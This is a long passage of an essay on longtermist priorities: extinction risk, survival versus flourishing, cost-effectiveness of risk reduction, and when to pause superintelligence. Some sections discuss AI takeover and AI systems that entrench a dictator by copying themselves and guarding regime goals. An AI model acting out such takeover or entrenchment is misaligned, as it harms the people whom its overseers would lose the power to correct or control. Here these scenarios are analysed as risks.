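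In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill questions whether a given amount of money or effort can do more good now than at any other time. If humanity will exist for a million centuries, the chance that a given century is the most influential might seem to be one in a million. Evidence that is 10,000 times as likely to appear in the most influential century as in any other would raise that chance to only about 1%. MacAskill also points out that people have steadily improved their understanding of how to shape the future. If this continues, later generations may use the same resources more effectively, which is a reason to save some for them.

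Critics reply that the present century is not like a random draw from the million. An early extinction would prevent every later century from having any influence. People who live while humanity occupies a single planet can also affect all of its descendants, whereas someone born after it has spread across thousands of stars may affect only a few. These are good reasons to give early centuries better odds than one in a million, but they don't show that the twenty-first matters more than the twenty-second.

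The case for preventing a catastrophe holds even if some later century turns out to matter more, because the time-of-perils calculation gives a large value whenever the risk is high now and will soon fall. In the discussion under *rule high stakes in not out*, one commenter argues that people should act on the possibility of a hinge even if they think it less than 50% likely, because overlooking a real hinge would be worse than wrongly believing in one. Another participant accepts this but adds that uncertainty may also justify investing some charitable money for later use. That money would be useless if a catastrophe killed everyone first, so the best split between spending and saving depends on how much of the danger falls in the next few decades.

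### Why the risk of extinction may make people impatient

A high risk of extinction can also change how much people care about the future in the first place. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare it with the ordinary risk of dying. In their model, each person has a constant chance *m* of dying in each period, and humanity has a constant chance *M* of going extinct. A purely selfish person gives something one period away a weight of

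**(1 − m)(1 − M)**

Such a person doesn't care which risk is responsible, because both would prevent them from enjoying the benefit. Someone who cares about their family as much as themselves thinks differently. If births exactly replace deaths, the family continues after any one member dies, and the weight becomes

**1 − M**

Having children therefore protects people's plans against their own deaths, but not against extinction, which would kill the children too.

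Suppose that each year a person has a 1% chance of dying and humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct. A selfish person gives a benefit 50 years away about 57% of its full weight, while a person who cares about a stable family line gives it 95%. If the annual extinction risk rises to 1%, the second person gives the benefit only about 61%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that as people come to see extinction as more likely, they will become less willing to make long-term investments, including in preventing extinction. That could increase the danger.

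This result comes from a mathematical model and uses no data on how people actually respond to a higher risk. The model also assumes a constant risk. If people expect one dangerous decade and then safety, they should discount everything after that decade by the same amount, and have no reason to care less about the year 3000 than about the year 2100. The paradox is also weaker for precautions that work quickly, since people alive today would receive much of the benefit.

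Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. People can then support the measure and also become more patient, because they expect a longer future. The two economists suggest that a pause in developing dangerous AI abilities, or certain kinds of safety research, might have this effect. Warnings about extinction could therefore be self-defeating if they come without a credible plan for preventing it.

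## What if humanity survives but uses the technologies badly?

In the formula for the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, *d* × (*A* − *C*), *A* is the average value of the possible futures in which humanity survives. These futures differ greatly. People might be free and prosperous for a million years, or they might live under a dictator whom AI keeps in power. Making the good futures more likely and the bad ones less likely raises *A*, even if the chance of survival stays the same.

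As with survival, the effect has to last. A cruel government that falls after 30 years is a disaster for the people who live under it, but it makes little difference to the total value of a million years. The difference would be much larger if values, institutions or power relations became fixed for a very long time, which is called lock-in.

### What would make bad use last?

Seizing a country by force has always required the help of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can ignore orders, but AI systems doing the same jobs might obey. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, suggests that the danger is greatest if AI develops at a medium speed, because a few people then have time to plan how to control it while governments don't have time to adapt. A coup can also give a dictator time to turn a temporary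 hold on power into a permanent one. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine a dictator who secures power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and by then has AI that can keep the regime in place indefinitely.

Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, the inner circle split, the people revolted or a foreign army invaded. Advanced AI could remove most of these weaknesses. An AI system ordered to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its goals against the original version. The ruler might also live indefinitely. Foreign rivals would remain a threat, so a regime that ruled the whole world would be the hardest to remove. Hutchinson notes that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring much new technology at once. This is a good reason to doubt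 that the first AI-backed regime would last, but a weaker one if that regime had already disarmed everyone else.

People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing it. Governments have to pay some attention to their citizens because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled all these roles, people who wanted their influence back would have little to bargain with. In the discussion under Hutchinson's essay, MacAskill expects that in most cases of disempowerment people would feel fairly content about it. If so, few would try to reverse it. He and Assadi think future people will probably understand the competitive pressures that push them aside, and could agree to restrain those pressures. They would have to agree while they still had some power.

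Mistreatment of animals or digital minds (computer programs that have experiences) could last because the victims can't vote or organise, and their owners profit from them. People already slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals a year, many of them after short lives in cramped sheds. Companies might run trillions of digital minds. Laws written while only a few exist, and while nobody can tell whether they feel anything, could determine how all later ones are treated.

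Coercive biotechnology has a precedent in the twentieth century, when the United States, Germany and Sweden sterilised people against their will. Those programmes ended when politics changed. A future government might try to prevent such a change by altering genes to make people more obedient. Children would inherit the alterations, and few of them might rebel. This is very speculative, because obedience depends on many genes and on upbringing. A ruler could more easily threaten people with a pathogen and keep the only vaccine, but that power would last only until someone else made a vaccine.

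Space settlement might lock in any of these arrangements. MacAskill and Assadi think a group that held a star system could probably defend it even against a much richer attacker, because the distances are enormous and the defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first settlers' values could then last as long as their settlements. Hutchinson is less sure, since later and faster ships might overtake the first ones. But anyone who relies on space settlement to end the time of perils should take this form of lock-in seriously, because if distance can protect humanity's survival for millions of years, it may also protect a bad government.

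### How likely is lock-in?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely this is. The closest thing to a careful forecast comes from the LEAP panel's May–June 2026 round, in which experts predicted how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, already are. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected little change overall. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) will turn authoritarian, for a total of at least four. The chance of five or more was 5%.

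This falls far short of a forecast of lock-in, because the index rates a country's politics at one moment and the rating can improve again. Germany, Italy and Japan were all under authoritarian rule in 1940 and are now among the eight democracies, although it took foreign armies to defeat those regimes. For the experts' scenario to end in lock-in, the new regimes would also have to make themselves permanent and overcome the rest of the world. If each of those steps had an illustrative 10% chance, the 25% would shrink to 0.25%. Lock-in could also begin in a country that is already authoritarian, or after 2040.

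Broader estimates are personal judgements. MacAskill thinks there is a more than 50% chance that something that happens by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation, though he puts it lower if the effect has to be predictable. He puts the chance of an event that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at less than 1%. In an earlier written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), he called lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied that his gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, but that he hadn't thought about it much.

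### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and Philip Trammell offer a simple way to compare the two kinds of work in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Let *S* (surviving) be the probability that humanity gets through this century without an event that all but guarantees a worthless future. Let *F* (flourishing) be the expected value of the future if it does, on a scale where extinction scores 0 and one of the best futures that people could realistically reach scores 1. Then

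**value of the future ≈ S × F**

Suppose *S* is 0.9 and *F* is 0.1. The value of the future is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Removing the remaining risk would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 11%. Raising *F* from 0.100 to 0.111 would have the same effect, since 0.9 × 0.111 is also about 0.1.

MacAskill and Trammell conclude that humanity stands to lose more through *F* than through *S*. In this example, a perfect solution to the problem of survival would add 0.01, while a perfect solution to the problem of flourishing would add 0.81, or 81 times as much. The first, third and fourth rows below use their figures, and the last shows what happens if the future is likely to be nearly as good as it could be:

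| S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from raising F to 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

They favour a ratio of about 100. The ratio depends heavily on how good the best futures are, because *F* measures everything against them. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) explains that a future could be far better than today's world and still score close to zero. A reader who doubts that anything could be ten times better than a world free of war, poverty and disease should use a much higher *F*, which sharply lowers the ratio.

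MacAskill and Trammell also argue that a world that needs saving is probably worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an *F* of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an *F* of 1% and a 38% risk. The average *F* is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one. The expected *F* is then 1.9%, so saving the world is worth about a fifth as much as it would be with an *F* of 10%.

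The size of this effect depends entirely on the invented figures. The effect would be weaker for a virus released by one disturbed scientist, which could strike a well-run world almost as easily as a badly run one. MacAskill and Trammell mention a case that points the other way, in which computers turn out to be capable of far more than people expect, making both AI takeover and extremely good futures more likely.

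### Can anyone raise F on purpose?

A large shortfall matters for present decisions only if someone can reduce it. Raising *F* from 0.100 to 0.111 means making the whole long-term future 11% better on average, and nobody has shown how to do even a small part of that. MacAskill and Trammell think their case is most likely to fail on tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort achieves.

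A single foundation can stockpile masks or fund research on aligning AI, but rights for digital minds or rules for settling space would need new laws and often international agreements. Work on these problems might also come too late, since the field of AI safety took many years to build. MacAskill and Trammell reply that AI safety looked hopeless a decade ago, and that people can start on small versions of the later problems. For example, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and companies already choose what values to give their AI systems.

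They guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so that the two roughly cancel. These ranges are too wide to show which work is more valuable. If flourishing is 10 times more neglected but 100 times less tractable, and the ratio in the table is 1.9, then work on survival is about five times as valuable. If the ratio is 100 and the other assumptions stay the same, work on flourishing is ten times as valuable. Neglect and difficulty may also have the same cause. Few people care who will own distant stars, which leaves plenty of work to do but makes it hard to persuade a government to do it.

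People also disagree about what a good future is. Almost every moral view condemns the death of everyone alive, but a society that one person considers ideal might horrify another. At the 2025 symposium, the AI researcher Tyler John offered the view, which he called cynical and oversimplified, that attempts to change humanity's long-term course are "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values. MacAskill's answer, in the introduction to the *Better Futures* essays, is to avoid choosing a final destination and aim instead for a society where existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful thought.

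That answer works much better for preventing lock-in than for pursuing an ideal. People who disagree about the best society, or don't know what it would look like, can still agree that no single person should control every army, or that a treaty on space should expire unless governments renew it. MacAskill's proposals in *Better Futures* include both preventing autocracy and making commitments explicitly temporary.

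In practice, the choice between survival and flourishing is often less stark than the model suggests. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor jackva objected that few actions predictably help one goal without helping the other. Slowing a race between AI companies, for instance, would give people more time to make the systems safe and to decide who should control them. But asteroid detection helps almost only with survival, and laws on the treatment of digital minds help almost only with flourishing.

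### All-or-nothing futures

Bostrom's maxipok rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, leaves no room for a future that is merely somewhat worse than it could have been. MacAskill and Assadi show the problem with an imaginary case. Terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered weapons, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also be somewhat authoritarian, and would make the future 5% worse forever. If a good future is worth 1, then

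**without the government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99**

**with the government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95**

Maxipok favours the government, even though the government lowers the expected value. The expected-value comparison would be different for people who count only those now alive. They would be weighing some loss of freedom against 83 million expected deaths, and could reasonably choose the government.

Focusing only on survival would make sense if every future were either nearly worthless or nearly perfect, and nothing anyone did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

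One argument is that any reasonably good society will eventually become nearly ideal. As people get extremely rich, they run out of selfish things to buy, so they could end up spending most of their money on doing good even if they only weakly want to. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to own more stars than anyone else. Generous people may also be wrong about what is good and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist. A dictator might refuse to listen to moral arguments.

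Another argument is that value has a ceiling. A hundred billion happy people living in peace seems to many close to the best anyone could want. At the 2025 symposium, MacAskill compared the certainty of a society like this with a gamble that had a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society 20 times as large. If value adds up across people, the gamble has twice the expected value, yet taking it seems wrong, which a ceiling would explain. But a ceiling would make futures all-or-nothing only if there were also a limit to how bad they could be. Otherwise they could range from slightly bad to unimaginably bad, and making a terrible one less terrible would be well worth doing.

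The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any ordinary one, so that every future except the best is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi don't know whether this is true. Some people report moments of joy for which they would give up years of life, but most people wouldn't risk a happy life for a small chance of such moments. Even if the best use is that much better, different groups may divide up space. If 30% of the resources go to people who use them in the best way, the future gets about 30% of the possible value.

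This is a convincing case against paying attention only to survival, but it doesn't show how to divide effort between survival and everything else. It also conflicts with Bostrom's view less than it seems to. His definition of existential catastrophe already includes a permanent tyranny that destroyed most of the future's value, so following maxipok means trying to prevent that too. The disagreement is about permanent losses too small to meet his definition, like the 5% in the example.

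Another possible defence of maxipok is that only catastrophes have lasting effects. Mogensen raised a version of this argument in 2025 during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, when members debated whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving futures in which people survive. He wrote that extinction is permanent, whereas changes to values and institutions tend to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill accepted that his case depends largely on lock-in, but thought that present choices could matter by influencing a later lock-in. For example, early laws on digital minds might shape a permanent settlement decades later.

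Another participant, Greg Colbourn, thought AI was about 90% likely to wipe out all life this century without a global moratorium. If he is right, improving the long-term future can wait. Michael St Jules reached the opposite conclusion from a person-affecting view. On that view, preventing extinction saves billions of people, but if humanity survives anyway, astronomically more later beings may have lives that could go well or badly.

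### Could the future be worse than nothing?

MacAskill and Trammell's model assumes that *F* is positive. If *F* is negative, raising *S* makes the expected future worse. *F* could be negative even if the future would probably be good. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the future is worth +1 and a 10% chance that it is worth −10. The expected value is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. If the bad future were worth only −1, its probability would have to exceed 50% for the expected value to be negative.

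In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, says they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely. Factory farming is the obvious reason for pessimism, since people created those animals to use them and may create digital minds for the same reason. Many people also feel that a hell ten times larger would be ten times worse, but that a paradise ten times larger would not be ten times better. If they are right, a small chance of an enormous hell can outweigh a large chance of a happy future.

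There are also good reasons for optimism. Many people want happiness for its own sake, while hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. At the symposium, John expected suffering to make up a very small part of what future people do with their resources, though he worried that the very worst outcomes might be much worse than the best ones are good. Pain may be stronger than joy in humans only because of how they evolved. An animal can die within minutes, but nothing that quick can improve its chances of having offspring by as much as death harms them. Designed minds need not have the same bias. Survivors can also notice and correct moral mistakes, as people did with legal slavery, unless lock-in prevents it.

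It is hard to be confident that *F* is positive, because that depends on how much weight to give extreme suffering, and people disagree deeply about this. But a pessimist doesn't have to welcome extinction. It would kill everyone now alive, and nearly every moral view forbids causing that. Working to improve the future is also a good response to the fear that it will be bad.

### Why AI takeover differs from a pandemic

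Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone saves the people now alive and makes a human future possible, whether good or bad. After an AI takeover, AI systems would probably go on using the Earth's resources and perhaps those of other stars. MacAskill therefore thinks AI safety affects who will guide the future rather than whether there will be one. He also thinks the human species would probably survive a takeover until at least 2100, because keeping some people alive would use almost none of a powerful AI's resources.

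In the formula, *C* is the value of the future if the catastrophe happens, and for AI it may be far from zero. Suppose a human future is worth −1, an AI-controlled one −5, and the future after a deadly pandemic 0. Preventing an AI takeover then improves the long-term future by 4, while preventing the pandemic makes it worse by 1, leaving aside the deaths. If the human future is instead worth +4 and the AI one +3, preventing a takeover gains only 1, but preventing the pandemic gains 4.

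How bad an AI takeover would be depends largely on whether the AI systems would be conscious. MacAskill thinks there is at least an 80% chance that many of them would be. Colbourn and others at the symposium doubted this. If the machines felt nothing, a universe of them would be worth about as much as an empty one, so a takeover would be about as great a loss as extinction.

A pandemic that killed all humans might not end civilisation on Earth forever either. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species would eventually build one if only humans died out. If there were a 60% chance of a successor as valuable as humanity, the expected long-term loss from extinction would be 40% of what people usually assume. Mogensen doubts that anything like human technological culture would evolve again, which would make an engineered pandemic perhaps the most important way for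 intelligent life on Earth to end for good. Whichever view is right, such a pandemic would kill 8.3 billion people.

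## How far can present action lower the probability, and at what cost?

Even a likely and terrible danger can be a poor place to spend money, because the money may hardly reduce it. Suppose $1 billion would lower one risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9999%, or another from 0.1% to 0.09%. If we count only people now alive, each life saved would cost about $120,000 for the larger risk and about $1,200 for the smaller one.

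The important quantity is how far each dollar or hour of work lowers the probability of catastrophe, and it is based on less measurement than any other in the argument. Thousands of researchers have said how likely they think a catastrophe is, but hardly anyone has tested how much a given programme would help. Even if no catastrophe happens, we can't tell from that alone which precaution prevented it, or whether any did.

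### What $250 billion buys

Millett and Snyder-Beattie put a price on one programme, the plan to bring the world's health systems up to international standards for a century. Their formula is

**cost per year of life saved = C / (N × L × R)**

*C* is the cost, $250 billion. *N* is the number of extinctions from biological weapons to expect this century, which is 0.00005 to 0.00014 on their power-law models. *L* is the number of years of life that extinction would prevent, and *R* is the share of the risk that the plan removes, which they assume is 1%. They calculate *L* as 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> and round it down to 10<sup>16</sup>. The lowest and highest costs are then

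**250,000,000,000 / (0.00014 × 10<sup>16</sup> × 0.01) ≈ $18**

**250,000,000,000 / (0.00005 × 10<sup>16</sup> × 0.01) = $50**

The same plan is much less cost-effective against smaller attacks. If one attack a century kills 10,000 to 100,000 people, and the plan prevents 20% of those deaths, each year of life saved costs $250,000 to $2.5 million. Preventing extinction looks more cost-effective because the loss would be far larger, even though the plan removes a smaller share of that risk.

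The 20% comes from the World Bank's estimate that better health systems would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended that figure to deliberate attacks. They lowered it to 1% for extinction because an attacker trying to kill everyone would probably design a weapon to defeat medical defences. That is a sensible reason for a lower number, but it gives no grounds for choosing 1% over 0.1%, which would make each year of life saved cost ten times as much. The US government planned to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no study that measured how far such spending had reduced the chance of an attack or a pandemic.

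### Three corrections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that sums like this one greatly overstate the benefit. One mistake is to confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in a single century. Bostrom's hundred million lives came from a cut of 10<sup>−8</sup> in the chance of losing a billion years of human life. If the risk is the same in every century, humanity has even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting that long only if

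**(1 − r)<sup>10,000,000</sup> ≥ 10<sup>−8</sup>**

This requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. A change that sounds tiny may therefore require an enormous fall in risk in every century, including distant ones over which people now alive have little control.

The health plan protects people for one century. What it saves depends on how long humanity would last afterwards, and here Thorstad finds another mistake, which is to ignore background risk. The figure of 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> assumes that nothing else will end humanity for 16,000 centuries. In the simple model with a constant risk, humanity can expect only 99 more centuries if the risk is 1% per century, and only four if it is 20%. Putting those numbers into the formula raises the cost about 160-fold and 4,000-fold:

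| Background risk per century | Expected future centuries | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 | $11–$31 |
| 1% | 99 | $1,800–$5,100 |
| 20% | 4 | $45,000–$125,000 |

The first row is lower than $18 to $50 because it uses the unrounded figure of 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Thorstad's own range for a 20% risk is $35,000 to $100,000 because he also counts the value of the present century.

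By his reckoning, the best health charities in poor countries save a year of life for about $100. The plan costs more than that on both corrected estimates. If the background risk is 1%, its cost is still well within what rich countries pay for medical care, and if the risk is 20%, it is near their usual limit of $100,000 per year of life. The correction removes the plan's astronomical value but doesn't show that it is a waste of money.

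Recent forecasts make a 1% chance of human extinction look closer to the truth than 20%. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 15% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, something will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The chance of extinction should be several times lower.

The other inputs can matter as much. If the 2008 conference survey was right to put extinction from an engineered pandemic at 2% by 2100, saving a year of life costs $250 even with a background risk of 20%. A time of perils, after which the danger all but vanishes, would also restore much of the original value. Someone who expects a 1% risk per century, but sees a 5% chance that the danger will all but vanish after this century, should count nearly 900 future centuries instead of 99. This lowers the power-law estimate to between $200 and $560.

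Thorstad's remaining correction is to the size of the future population. Women worldwide had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. In most developed countries, the average has been well below two for decades. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the worldwide average settles at 1.66, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity first. Thirty billion lives of 80 years total 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> years of life, about 6,700 times fewer than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. The plan would then cost roughly $74,000 to $210,000 per year of life.

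Nobody can confidently forecast birth rates centuries ahead. Groups with large families might become most of the population, or technology might make children easier to raise. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups with the largest families, and that washing machines and shorter working hours have not reversed the trend. These are good reasons to expect a population smaller than 10 billion, but weaker reasons to rule out a large one. A 1% chance of the original 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> years would be worth far more than Geruso and Spears's entire forecast.

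Slower growth in space also weakens the case for work on human survival. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on a health programme that adds 10,000 healthy years of life for certain with spending it on work that slightly raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. If people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the survival work is better as long as the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad changes the model so that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before they move on, that limit falls to about 0.15%.

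### How anyone knows what a measure would achieve

All three corrections change *L*, the size of the loss, but not the assumed 1%. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety also relies on an assumed reduction in risk, with $1 billion removing as large a share as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume for $250 billion.

With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives at stake, the AI spending saves a life for about $1 and the health plan for about $1,800 to $5,000. If the AI spending were a thousand times less effective than assumed, it would cost about $1,000 per life counting future people, but $12 million per life counting only people now alive. An error of that size would change the decision for anyone who cares mainly about the present population.

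The effect of asteroid detection on risk is much better established than the effect of any AI safety programme. Astronomers can count how many large asteroids they have found and estimate how many remain, so they know roughly how much telescopes reduce the danger. Thorstad cites an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that early asteroid detection in the 1980s and 1990s cost 14 cents per expected life saved, though that figure depends on the size of the future population.

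For AI and biology, the closest substitute is conditional forecasts. In the 2025 biorisk study, experts expected strong safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI would add. A broader study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that, if companies carry on as they are, these experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from cyberattacks and weapons. According to the software company Airia, the experts put no category below 5% even with practical countermeasures. Those countermeasures would therefore reduce the 21.5% risk from dangerous capabilities by at most 16.5 percentage points. The MIT study's catastrophes can include intangible harm, so its figures are not forecasts of extinction.

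The Forecasting Research Institute has started asking AI models how policy could change catastrophic risk, and the launch paper for its AIRO dashboard includes preliminary forecasts under different policies. The institute also publishes forecasts for different speeds of AI progress, which give a rough idea of what slowing down could achieve. If AI improves faster than expected over the next six months, the models' forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by about 0.2 percentage points, or at least 1.6 million expected deaths. A policy that prevented the faster progress would prevent that many expected deaths only if speed itself causes the extra danger. Faster progress might instead be a sign of another cause, such as a fierce race between companies, which the policy could leave in place.

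People who campaign for a policy also have to ask how much they can change its chance of adoption. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that a panel of forecasters from the Swift Centre estimated a 19% chance that deliberate restraint, by governments or companies, will delay AI that matches top human experts by a year or more. Suppose such a delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of a delay from 19% to 19.1%. The campaign then lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. It saves an expected 83,000 people now alive, at about $120 each, before counting any harm the delay does. Both the reduction in risk from a delay and the campaign's effect on the chance of one are invented, and the campaign's effect would be very hard to verify even afterwards.

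Some cheap measures look promising despite the uncertainty. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote, the office that supports the treaty against biological weapons had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Spending at the higher level for a century would cost $7.7 billion, and would be as cost-effective as the health plan if it removed only 0.03% of the extinction risk from biological weapons.

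### Precautions that backfire

In the formula for the benefit of an action, *d* can be negative. If a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, it lowers the risk by 0.02 points in expectation. Someone who overlooks the possible harm will think the expected benefit is three times as large as it is.

AI safety research can do harm because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which attracts money for building stronger systems. It can also lead people to take risks they would otherwise have refused. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, since selfish actors will accept worse gambles than humanity should. Suppose a company will launch a dangerous system only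 if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 5%. If a new technique lowers that chance from 8% to 4%, the company goes ahead, and the world's risk from that system rises from zero to 4%. But if the company was going to launch anyway, the same technique halves the risk.

Restraint by one company or country can backfire by giving the lead to a less careful rival. Suppose a careful company has a 70% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and otherwise a rival does so with a 15% risk. The total risk is

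**0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%**

If the careful company pauses, it may cut its own risk to 3% but lower its chance of finishing first to 40%. The total then rises to

**0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 15% = 10.2%**

With a longer lead, the pause might lower the leader's chance of finishing first only to 65%. The total would be 7.2%, and the pause would be worthwhile. The case for pausing therefore depends heavily on the size of the lead, and the Swift Centre's forecasters disagreed about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay caused by deliberate restraint would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%.

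An agreement that covers the rival avoids this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down and for democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The historian Niall Ferguson responds sceptically in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), treating the sudden consensus around this idea as a bad sign. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes Ord's more hopeful view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because existing systems will make the danger visible. Such an agreement becomes less likely if AI begins to improve itself so quickly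 that whoever starts first gains a lead of many years.

Biological research can create the danger it is meant to prevent. In one experiment, scientists with no hostile intent modified mousepox so that it killed every infected mouse and defeated a vaccine. Published results like these can help an attacker as well as a doctor, and nobody can withdraw them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic also has a 0.016% to 0.8% chance each year of starting one by accident. If such a pandemic killed 4 million to 80 million people, the range in one assessment for an escaped natural flu virus, the expected toll would be between 640 and 640,000 deaths a year. The research would have to prevent at least that many deaths to be justified. Work on masks, air filters or ways to detect any pathogen carries much less of these risks.

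### The benefits that delay postpones

Slowing AI down can do harm even if nobody misuses the extra time, because it postpones whatever good AI would do. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, weighs that good against the risk of extinction. In the paper's 2023 version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society should stop when the value of a year of life, as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year, reaches

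**growth rate / extinction risk = 10% / 1% = 10**

"The A.I. Dilemma" models an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction. In the model, society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth more than 10 times annual consumption per person, a limit found by dividing the growth rate by the risk. The multiple is about 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being approaches a ceiling instead, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the limit falls to 5, so the United States should never start using the AI.

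Jones chose these annual risks only as illustrations. The model is more useful for showing how much health gains raise the risk worth accepting. In a version with a one-off risk and a ceiling on well-being, people should accept up to a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% growth, and up to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. The second figure is higher because extra years of life, unlike extra wealth, compensate directly for a risk of death.

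Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to establish the case for putting safety before speed, takes this further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people now alive, and compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years on average, compared with 40 now. Launching superintelligence at once, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if

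**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any *x* below 97%. The limit is that high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would accept a 97% chance of death for a small chance of a very long life, and Bostrom does not recommend it. In his later models, people can wait for AI to become safer, and they value the next ten years more than ten years in the distant future, as most people do. The best delay is then usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety research progresses slowly but steadily, because fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless.

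Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come once researchers can study the finished system, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing before full use, typically for months or a few years. This advice depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment, when they have a finished superintelligence and rivals are close behind. Bostrom also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. A pause could also depend on the evidence instead of lasting for a fixed time. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes giving independent AI forecasters access to companies' code and research notes, and regulating development according to the chance of disaster they predict.

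Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which extends Jones's work to include pauses, carries an August 2025 correction for a coding error. The corrected code favours a pause under some assumptions. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's conclusion. He reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critic that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but thought it worth learning what that view implies.

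### Is a year's delay worth it?

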